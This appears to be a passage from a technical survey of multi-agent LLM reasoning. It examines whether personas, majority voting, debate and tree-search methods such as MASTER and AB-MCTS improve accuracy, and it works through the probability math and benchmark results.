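Most of the early evidence for personas does not establish whether they improve performance. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas for this purpose. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some, including the MetaGPT paper, did not include a no-persona baseline.

They then ran that comparison on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total. Telling a model it was an expert in the task's subject helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B when told it was an expert in the question's subfield, such as ancient history, which improved its results on 37% of tasks and harmed them on none. But when Gemma 2 27B was told it was an expert in a very narrow topic, it got worse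 on 22% of tasks and improved on only half as many.

Irrelevant details did more damage. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst persona in each group, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour. Still, it shows that inventing such details for each agent risks lowering accuracy for no known benefit. Instructions to counteract the problem worked only for the largest models.

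Later studies mostly find that personas change style more than correctness. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four prompting methods on 1,140 questions across 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small, but the answers differed considerably in how they conveyed expertise. Language models judged the answers, and they may favour professional-sounding text. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion, stated in its title.

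### Do personas make a team more varied?

A persona that doesn't help a single agent could still help a team if it led the agents to make different mistakes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. Their team for grade-school mathematics included a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Individually, these agents averaged 80.5% on GSM8K, against 87.1% for agents without personas, but with a majority vote both teams scored about 94%. On medical examination questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist did better than five identical agents, scoring 82.4% against 79.4% with a vote and 84.2% against 80.5% after two rounds of debate.

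Other tests found small effects from personas and agent diversity. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) removed parts of a debate system one at a time. Removing the personas lowered accuracy, but less than removing the component that chooses which peers each agent reads. In *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains pairs of generators and critics, the effect of agent diversity was small and not statistically significant over ten runs.

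*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents. Adding agents made the wording more varied but did not consistently make the meaning more varied, so a single agent could produce about as much variety of meaning as a team. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied open-ended idea generation, attributes most of the loss of diversity to how agents are connected. The more they have to coordinate, the more alike their ideas become. The study also finds that authority-driven dynamics suppress variety of meaning, so roles can make the loss worse.

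*Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Teams with finely divided expertise produced less similar outputs than teams following a structured workflow, and the paper links this to better reasoning. However, it measured similarity by comparing embeddings of whole responses, so two agents that explain the orange problem in very different words could count as dissimilar even if both forget the change.

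### Debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the form of debate that most later studies test:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The program copies the other agents' reasoning and answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. All the agents answer again at the same time.
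4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the team's answer.

Suppose three agents begin the orange problem with answers of $6, $16 and $16. Before the next round, the two agents that answered $16 read a solution that subtracts the $20 change, and may add the missing step to their own. The agent that answered $6 reads two solutions that agree on $16, and may switch to that answer. The team's final answer depends on which effect is stronger.

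Du and colleagues found that debate beat single-model baselines on six tasks. A single model is a weak baseline because debate also ends in a vote, which could improve accuracy by itself. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before any debate. They used five agents on seven test sets and tested debates in which agents read all the others' answers, read only some of them, or communicated through a central agent. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

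| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote scored higher and used five calls, while two rounds of debate in which every agent reads all the others' responses used 15. For Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from one set of arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without the arithmetic set.

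### How a vote amplifies a small lead

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five agents independently picks the right one with probability 0.6. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. With 101 agents, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each agent is usually wrong, adding agents makes the vote less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time.

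Choi and colleagues prove a general version. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of agents, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²].

The guarantee requires only that the right answer be the most likely one, even if its probability is well below half. With four options, the right one at 40% and the next at 30%, the guarantee starts to apply above 400 agents. It therefore explains why voting works with many agents, but it is of little use for predicting how a team of five will perform.

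The calculation also assumes independent errors. If all five agents are always right or wrong together, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one agent. Samples from one model are independent on any given question, but questions differ in difficulty. If a model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy is 60%, and voting can't improve it.

Most teams fall between these extremes. *TRACE* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the number of independent voters that n agents are worth:

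n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. At ρ = 1/6, five agents are worth three, and the 68% in the example falls to about 65%. At ρ = 1/4, no number of agents is ever worth more than four.

Using different models lowers the correlation between errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on difficult science questions, though based on few questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. When several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored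 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote also weighted the weakest models equally with the best one, which would lower its score even without shared errors.

### Why debate may leave the average unchanged

To explain why debate added so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts, and this share is its belief in the answer. In each round, it adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding to them is a Bayesian update.)

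Suppose five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each agent's belief in the right answer is 60%. If four of them give the right answer in the first round, everyone's counts become seven and three, and the belief rises to 70%. If only two do, the counts become five and five, and the belief drops to 50%. On average, three of the five are right, so the counts become six and four and the belief stays at 60%.

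In general, if an agent has A counts in total, believes the right answer with probability p, and reads n answers that are each right with average probability p, its expected belief afterwards is

(A·p + n·p) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Individual debates can go well or badly, but gains and losses cancel on average.

The result applies to the average agent. The team's vote can still get worse, because debate reduces the independence that makes voting useful. In the five-agent example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the agents' chances of being right have risen or fallen together, and the vote is right 66.7% of the time.

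The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it may not hold when agents are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbours. Choi and colleagues show that when agents differ but all read one another, the pooled belief can stay constant even though individual beliefs change.

The more questionable assumption is that agents only count answers, so a solution that accounts for the $20 change has the same weight as one that ignores it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's critique of what it reads, and shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if that critique favours correct answers. It proposes training models to critique in this way. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same average rise by weighting answers by confidence, provided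 that confident agents are more often right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory, by Hu et al. (2025), in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's answers. In that theory, debate can beat a vote under assumptions that include a correct answer being present at the start.

### Testing the constant-belief result

Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But on arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the team's vote after three rounds scored 67%. If debate had left average accuracy unchanged, the vote should not have fallen that far below a single agent, so debate reduced accuracy on that task.

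They also tried to push the process towards correct answers. When agents that reached the right answer were not allowed to change it, five rounds of debate with Qwen averaged 82.9% instead of 70.8%, but this requires the answer key. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead of the correct one. Letting agents keep an answer that matched the majority gave 75.2%, and making them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time gave 75.8%. Both did better than ordinary debate but worse than a plain vote, which scored 76.9%.

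In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that debate added little to a vote with Qwen2.5-3B, which fits the theory. The results with the newer Qwen3-4B don't fit it. Average accuracy over eight test sets was 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with 20-sample self-consistency at a matched budget. Most of that gain comes from a set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. The average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points. This is evidence that debate can beat voting, but not that it does so reliably.

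Their accounting shows what any debate has to achieve. The gain over a vote is

H·R + M·I − V·L.

H is the share of questions that the vote gets wrong even though at least one agent starts with the right answer, and debate corrects a fraction R of these. M is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and debate corrects a fraction I of these. V is the share that the vote gets right, and debate changes a fraction L of these to wrong answers. As the vote becomes more accurate, debate has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

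An outvoted answer can become the final answer only if the evidence for it outweighs the extra votes against it. If three agents answer $16 and two answer $6, and the model that writes the final answer has no initial bias toward either, the argument for $6 must outweigh the one-vote difference.

### Conformity

Agents may also give the majority more weight than it deserves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with the group on about 32% of the trials where it unanimously gave a wrong answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for the same behaviour in language models, which can give up a correct judgement to match their peers even on simple problems.

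*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested debating agents on Knights and Knaves puzzles with a third type of character, the spy, who may lie or tell the truth. Agents labeled every character's type, then discussed one character at a time and could change their labels after each discussion. Pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct a mistake on their own. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), weak models corrected only 3.6% of their mistaken stances. Some teams overturned a wrong consensus, and sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement.

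An agent that gives in to the majority may still have the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that agents that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented their original premise. The other agents can't use that premise because they read only the text each agent writes.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and assigning no roles or personas. In the debate condition, agents revised their answers after reading the other nine. In the self-correction condition, agents reread only their own previous answer before revising. In a third condition, agents read solutions to unrelated problems. All three conditions ended in a vote. They tested the teams on GSM-Hard,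 a version of GSM8K with larger, less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult multiple-choice subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction | Debate tokens ÷ self-correction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
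| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in every row of the table, though the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens according to the abstract, although the detailed counts put the lower end at 2.2. Nearly all the extra tokens are input, because every agent reads the responses of nine others in each round. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate used 15,812 input tokens per problem and self-correction used 3,060, while both produced about 2,400 output tokens.

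The models failed in different ways. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' solutions. Ministral also did much worse when shown unrelated solutions than when correcting itself, so much of the damage came from the longer prompt. Qwen and Llama moved towards agreement instead. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen agents ended a debate on the same answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, and agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. The 85.5% figure includes cases where the common answer was right, so it can't be compared directly with Asch's 32%.

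On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents changed 12.9% of their correct answers to wrong ones and fixed 18.9% of their wrong answers. At these rates, the losses and gains cancel out when about 59% of answers are already right. Qwen started at 57.3% and the team finished at 60.7%, so the exchanges were close to neutral, much as Choi and colleagues' theory predicts. Bertalanič and Fortuna, however, call the exchanges constructive and blame the vote for the team's poor result.

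On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that read only two peers still adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when they read nine, and accuracy never exceeded that of self-correction. A higher temperature made the first answers more varied, but on GSM-Hard it also made agents conform more.

The setup made it hard for agents to persuade each other by argument. The program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens and listed the most confident peer first, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents favoured that peer. The experiment is strong evidence against unstructured debate among identical small models, but it did not test critics, judges or larger models.

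### Which questions debate rescues

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program could use it only on the questions where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement among three samples identifies those questions. They compared a single answer, a three-sample vote, and a debate in which two agents critiqued each other and a moderator gave the verdict. Each method had the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question, but actual use differed. On MuSiQue, Llama typically generated 26 tokens for the vote and 518 for the debate.

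Debate was the best method in only one of four combinations of model and test set. With Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. A selector that picked a method that worked for each question, whenever there was one, would have scored 57.7%. The table divides the 300 MuSiQue questions by how Llama's three samples voted. "Rescued" means the vote was wrong and the debate was right, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

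| Three samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differed, debate rarely did harm, because the vote was seldom right to begin with. But the rescued questions were split almost evenly among unanimous votes, two-to-one votes and three-way splits. The abstract says that 66% of them had a unanimous but wrong vote, but in the breakdown that figure (31 of 47) also includes two-to-one votes, and only 36% (17 of 47) had a unanimous one. With Ministral, all three samples differed on about half of the rescued questions (14 of 27).

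The 17 unanimous cases still matter because no aggregator could have found the right answer among three identical wrong ones. They count as newly solved in Zhao and colleagues' accounting. The discussion may not explain all of these successes, since the debaters wrote new opening answers, one of which may already have been right.

Starting a debate only when all three samples differed raised accuracy over the best fixed method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hu and colleagues also tried to detect unanimous mistakes by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change it. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 in which it had been right, so the question was useless for deciding when to debate. They could not tell whether the model was giving in to the challenge or just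 following the prompt's format.

### Different models and structured roles

A team of different models can produce answers that copies of one model would not. Wu and colleagues compared mixed and uniform teams on their logic puzzles, and varied team size, speaking order, number of rounds and whether agents could see one another's confidence. The strength of the individual models and the diversity of the team mattered most, while speaking order and visible confidence made little difference. A mixed team is useful only if its stronger models can change the others' answers, or if the aggregator can identify the stronger models.

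Debate performance also depends on which model gets which role. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, hold a preliminary contest for each role. Candidate models write a proposal suited to the role, other models score the proposals, and the winner takes the role in the debate. This method beat giving every role to one model by up to 74.8%, and random assignment by up to 29.7%, depending on the task. The gain comes from matching models to roles and doesn't measure the effect of how role prompts are worded.

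Functional roles can help by bringing in new information, which personas can't do. A checker that runs unit tests, or a researcher that looks up a document, gives the team evidence that depends on the truth rather than on how many agents repeat an answer. A critic that is the same model with a different instruction has no such evidence and has to find the mistake by reading. Hu and colleagues' debate had critics and a moderator, yet scored 60.7% on GSM8K with Llama, compared with 83.3% for the three-sample vote. Token limits may explain part of that gap, since each debater had 192 tokens for its opening answer and each voting sample had 320.

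## How tree search and agent roles are combined

Plain tree search already uses some model calls to propose thoughts and others to score them. Combined systems add agents to this loop. The tree is meant to provide alternatives, and the agents are meant to improve the checking. Each agent can search a separate tree, with the results combined only in a final vote. Agents can also share one tree, in which either every node is an agent or several different models take turns extending it. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues lists such collaborative search as a way to get around the limits of a single model on complex tasks like software engineering.

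### A tree inside each agent

Haji, Tabar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent*, give each of several agents, called Reasoners, its own tree search. They argue that agents in existing teams explore too few lines of reasoning, and that a tree explores more of them but can still return a flawed one. Their system therefore checks each tree's result before counting it:

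1. Each Reasoner generates five candidate thoughts for the question.
2. An evaluator scores the five, and the Reasoner keeps only the best.
3. The Reasoner repeats this once from the thought it kept. After two levels it has a complete chain with an answer.
4. A Thought Validator reads each chain separately and accepts or rejects it. It checks the logic, the factual claims, and whether the chain covers everything in the question.
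5. The accepted chains vote.
6. If no answer has a majority of the accepted votes, the Reasoners start a new round with the Validator's feedback, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The winning answer is

S* = argmax over S of Σᵢ Vᵢ · δ(S = Sᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the answer of Reasoner i, Vᵢ is 1 if the Validator accepted its chain and 0 if not, and δ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three Reasoners answer the orange problem with $16, $16 and $6. An ordinary vote returns $16. If the Validator rejects one of the $16 chains because it ignores the $20 change, each answer has one vote. Neither has a majority, so a new round starts with that objection in the prompts. If the Validator rejects both $16 chains, $6 wins on a single vote. But if it accepts both $16 chains, whose arithmetic is correct, and rejects the $6 chain, the wrong answer wins unanimously instead of two to one.

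The evaluator ranks five thoughts and always keeps one, even if all five are bad, whereas the Validator can reject every chain, which makes the system try again.

### Results on GSM8K

Haji and colleagues tested the system on 500 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | One tree | Several trees with Validator | Gain over one tree |
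|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 2.0 |

The gains average 5.05 points, although the abstract reports 5.6%. Most of the improvement comes from the two weaker models. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, and the whole system answered only five more questions correctly than a plain prompt did.

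Each Reasoner needs about 20 calls, which generating ten candidate thoughts and scoring each one separately would account for. With GPT-3.5, a single tree used an average of 4,000 tokens per question, compared with 256 for one chain of thought. With GPT-4o-mini, it used 10,600 compared with 341, or about 31 times as many. The full system uses this many tokens for each Reasoner, plus those for the Validator's calls and any further rounds.

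The comparison with a single tree changes three things at once: several Reasoners vote, the Validator removes some chains, and a failed vote leads to another attempt. The most useful missing baseline is the same group of Reasoners voting without a Validator. Suppose there are three, each right 75.4% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right

0.754³ + 3 × 0.754² × 0.246 = 0.848

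of the time, slightly above the 84.2% that GPT-3.5 scored with the Validator. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 89.8%, against a measured 89.0%. Real errors overlap more than this assumes. For GPT-4o-mini the formula predicts 98.0%, far above the 92.2% that the system reached. The calculation therefore can't show that the Validator was useless, but voting alone could account for the whole gain on the weaker models.

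The other missing baseline is self-consistency with the same number of tokens. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later measured self-consistency with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Voting scored 88.0% with four chains and 90.4% with 32. The prompts included worked examples and single chains were already right 84.0% of the time, so these results are not directly comparable with those of Haji and colleagues. Still, voting among 32 plain chains was at least as accurate as Haji and colleagues' method, which used several trees and a Validator.

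Haji and colleagues also read through the trees and found that a fixed depth of two levels suited few problems well. On easy questions, the second level added complexity and sometimes introduced errors, while hard questions needed more than two levels.

### Agents as nodes of one tree

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, build a single tree in which every node is an agent. All the agents have similar instructions and differ in where they start from. Each one takes a step towards the answer and then checks its own step:

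1. The first agent reads the problem, writes a thought and chooses an action, such as a search query. It carries out the action and records the result.
2. A second call checks the key facts in that step. Gan and colleagues call this Validation.
3. A third call, the Assessment, reads the step and the fact check. It produces a score for progress towards a solution and a level of confidence in that score.
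4. The program selects the agent with the highest UCT value and creates two child agents. Their prompts include the parent's step, fact check and assessment.
5. When an agent gives a final answer, another call judges whether it is correct. If the answer passes, the search ends. If it fails, the program passes the agent's reward up the path to the root and updates the value of every agent on the way.
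6. If no answer has passed when the limit on expansions is reached, the program returns the finished answer with the highest reward.

The judgement in step 5 has the same function as Haji and colleagues' Validator, but the search ends at the first accepted answer, without a vote. If that answer is wrong, it is still the final answer.

MASTER leaves out the rollouts of ordinary MCTS, which nobody can grade on a question-answering task without the answer key. Gan and colleagues also estimate that a reliable average needs more than 30 rollouts. They use the model's own score as a starting value and correct it only when a final answer fails. An agent's UCT value is its initial score r₀ until the first such correction. After that it is

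c₀ · r₀ + (1 − c₀) · r̄ + [1 / (10√2 · c₀)] · √(ln N / n).

Here c₀ is the model's confidence in the initial score, from 0.1 to 1, and r̄ is the average reward passed back from failed answers below the agent. n is the number of these rewards the agent has received, and N is the total number received by the agent and its siblings. High confidence gives more weight to the initial score and shrinks the exploration bonus.

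Suppose agents A and B are siblings with initial scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The program expands A, and a child of A gives a final answer that fails with a reward of 0.2. Since N is 1 and ln 1 is 0, there is no bonus yet. If the confidence in A's score was 0.5, A's value falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and B now ranks above it. If the confidence was 0.9, A's value falls only to 0.74, so A still ranks first. At a confidence of 1, failures have no effect on the estimate. The formula works well only if the model is confident when it is right, because an overconfident score keeps the search on a bad branch.

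### MASTER against LATS

Gan and colleagues ran MASTER with GPT-4 on 100 HotpotQA questions, three times each. It answered 76.0% correctly, compared with 71.0% for LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), an earlier method that runs MCTS with a single model. MASTER used an average of 10,937 tokens per question and LATS used 185,392, about 17 times as many.

Much of that difference comes from the settings. LATS ran with five branches per expansion and up to 50 attempts. MASTER ran with two branches and at most three expansions, so its tree had no more than seven agents. Gan and colleagues didn't test LATS with a similarly small tree, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from a better search method rather than tighter search limits.

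However, Gan and colleagues point out that LATS compares its attempts with the correct answer during the search and stops once one matches. Its 71.0% is therefore close to an oracle best-of-N figure. MASTER scored at least as high without access to the correct answers.

The five-point lead is still uncertain. With 100 questions and 76% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 points. Repeating the experiment three times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not from the choice of questions.

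### Checking and branching

Gan and colleagues also removed or changed parts of MASTER one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent on HotpotQA and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the program has to find a product that fits a description. The baseline is ReAct, an older method in which a single chain alternates between reasoning and actions.

| Setting | HotpotQA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
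| Full system, two branches | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Three branches | 76.3 | 79.7 |
| One branch | 73.3 | 79.7 |
| No exploration bonus | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| Initial score only | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Bonus that ignores confidence | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| No fact check | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Random initial scores | 23.3 | 15.7 |
| ReAct | 42.0 | 32.0 |

Removing the fact check lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 13.7 points, while going from two branches to one lowered it by 2.7, or fewer than three questions out of 100. All the settings were tested on the same questions, so the differences between them are more reliable than the 4.3-point standard error suggests, but 2.7 points is still too small to show that branching helped. The loss from removing the fact check is too large to attribute to chance, especially since the loss on WebShop was even larger.

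When MASTER uses one branch, each expansion adds a single child, so the tree is close to a plain chain of checked steps. This version still scored 31 points above ReAct on HotpotQA, so most of MASTER's advantage over a single chain seems to come from checking, scoring and retrying.

The fact check may help both by giving the scoring call better information and by guiding the child agents, which read it before taking their next step. For example, a note that a retrieved article is about the wrong person can redirect the next search even when there is only one branch. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but the second would explain why the one-branch version did so well.

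With random initial scores, MASTER did much worse on both tasks than ReAct, which uses no search. A likely reason is that MASTER is allowed few expansions, and a random choice often extends an agent near the root, leaving no expansions to finish an answer. HotpotQA questions take several steps, and MASTER solved none of them when allowed only one expansion.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Yao and colleagues that proposals matter more than evaluation in Game of 24. Differences between the tasks explain at least part of the conflict. One wrong equation makes a Game of 24 puzzle unsolvable, so the search has to keep other options. HotpotQA and WebShop let a single chain recover from mistakes, which already provides some of the backtracking that a tree would. On HotpotQA, a bad query wastes a step, but the next query can still find the right article. WebShop has a button for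 returning to the previous page, which Gan and colleagues suggest is why the number of branches barely mattered there.

The confidence-weighted formula has weaker support. On HotpotQA, removing the exploration bonus lowered performance by only 2.3 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems with tests, all four versions of the formula scored 91.0% because the test results made the model so confident in its scores that the versions became nearly identical. The best evidence for the formula comes from WebShop, where removing confidence from the bonus lowered performance by 12.3 points. Gan and colleagues warn that smaller open models may not score their own steps as accurately as GPT-4.

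### Several models expanding one tree

In MASTER, one model produces every branch, so the branches may share its blind spots. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this with Mixture-of-Search-Agents, in which four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters extend the same tree. It builds on RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an MCTS method whose thoughts each consist of a sub-question and its answer. One round works as follows:

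1. The program selects a node with the ordinary UCT formula.
2. It picks a model to write a sub-question, then other models to write further ones. They work independently, so that each sub-question can open a different direction.
3. Several models answer each sub-question.
4. Each model then acts as an aggregator: it reads all the candidate answers to the sub-question and writes a combined answer.
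5. The original and combined answers vote together. The winner and its sub-question become a new node.
6. The program continues to a final answer. Its reward depends on how many of the search's other final answers agree with it.

In the orange problem, the sub-question might be how much the buyer spent. Suppose one model answers $30 and two answer $50. A vote now would put $50 into the tree. If the two mistaken models account for the $20 change after reading the third answer, all three combined answers are $30, and $30 wins by four votes to two. But if the correct model switches to $50, then $50 wins by five votes to one. Yang and colleagues rely on the mistaken models correcting themselves, citing earlier evidence that models often improve an answer after seeing others'. The conformity experiments with debating agents show that a correct model can also switch to the majority's wrong answer.

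The table shows average accuracy over GSM8K, StrategyQA, Math500 and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. The single model is Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Models | Average | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 128 chains | 1 | 76.95 | 52.2 |
| Vote among 128 chains | 4 | 77.87 | 53.8 |
| Tree search | 1 | 77.63 | 53.0 |
| Tree search with aggregator | 1 | 78.26 | 54.8 |
| Tree search | 4 | 78.98 | 54.6 |
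| Tree search with aggregators | 4 | 79.97 | 56.6 |

Yang and colleagues gave each single-model search roughly the same number of calls as its four-model counterpart. At that budget, using four models added 1.35 points without aggregators and 1.71 points with them. The full system scored 2.1 points above a vote among 128 chains from the same four models. Yang and colleagues did not match the budgets of the searches and the votes, but more voting would probably not close the gap. When they doubled the number of chains to 256, the four-model average fell slightly, to 77.54%.

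The single-model baseline uses Llama, although GLM-4 9B scored higher with one chain of thought, averaging 71.2% to Llama's 70.0% and leading by four points on StrategyQA. Some of the gain from mixing models may therefore come from replacing Llama with a better model on certain questions. A search using GLM alone would have tested this.

Using different models to propose helped more than using different models to aggregate. Switching to a single proposer model in the full system lowered the average by 1.23 points, compared with 0.47 for a single aggregator model. This agrees with the Game of 24 results.

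Raising the temperature made a single model's search more varied, but accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the best temperature differed between test sets. The four-model search, with its default settings, did better than the single-model search. Adding models generally raised accuracy, though on Math500 the fourth one lowered it slightly.

Giving the search more kinds of steps improved results about as much as adding models. Besides posing sub-questions, the search in rStar can write a single step, finish the solution at once, answer a sub-question again or rephrase the problem. With Llama alone, these additional actions raised the average from 77.63% to 79.66%, close to the four-model system's 79.97%. Combining the additional actions with four models raised it to 81.54%.

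### Letting the search choose the model

Yang and colleagues spread the calls almost evenly among the models. Multi-model AB-MCTS instead learns during the search which model is doing well on the current problem and calls it more often. It is based on a single-model method that Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) designed in *Wider or Deeper?* for tasks where a program can score every answer.

Each node in AB-MCTS (Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search) is a complete answer. The search can go wider by generating a new answer or go deeper by refining an existing one. Standard MCTS fixes the number of children in advance, but a language model can always produce another answer from the same prompt. AB-MCTS therefore treats "generate a new child" as an extra option at every node. This option has no children, so UCT can't give it a value. Misaki and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead.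 For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the score that option might produce. It draws one number from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw.

In one version, the distribution for an option with past scores r between 0 and 1 is a Beta distribution with parameters

α = ½ + Σ r and β = ½ + Σ (1 − r).

Suppose two new programs passed 20% and 40% of the tests, and two refinements passed 80% and 90%. The distribution for going wider, which means writing a new program, has parameters 1.1 and 1.9 and a mean of 0.37. The distribution for going deeper, which means refining an existing one, has parameters 2.2 and 0.8 and a mean of 0.73. The search will usually refine, but some draws will favour a new program. As scores accumulate, the distributions narrow and such draws become rarer.

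Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and standard MCTS on competitive programming problems. With GPT-4o, every version of AB-MCTS outperformed both at the full budget of 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal until the budget passed 64 calls. However, AB-MCTS uses more input tokens than repeated sampling for the same number of calls, because its refinement prompts contain earlier answers and their test results.

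Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* extends the method to several models. After choosing where to expand the tree, the program chooses a model, again by Thompson sampling. It uses a mixture of models early on, then increasingly favours those whose answers have scored well. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) describes a version that chooses the model first and the node second. It also keeps a separate option to generate with each model at every node, so that it can track each model's prospects there.

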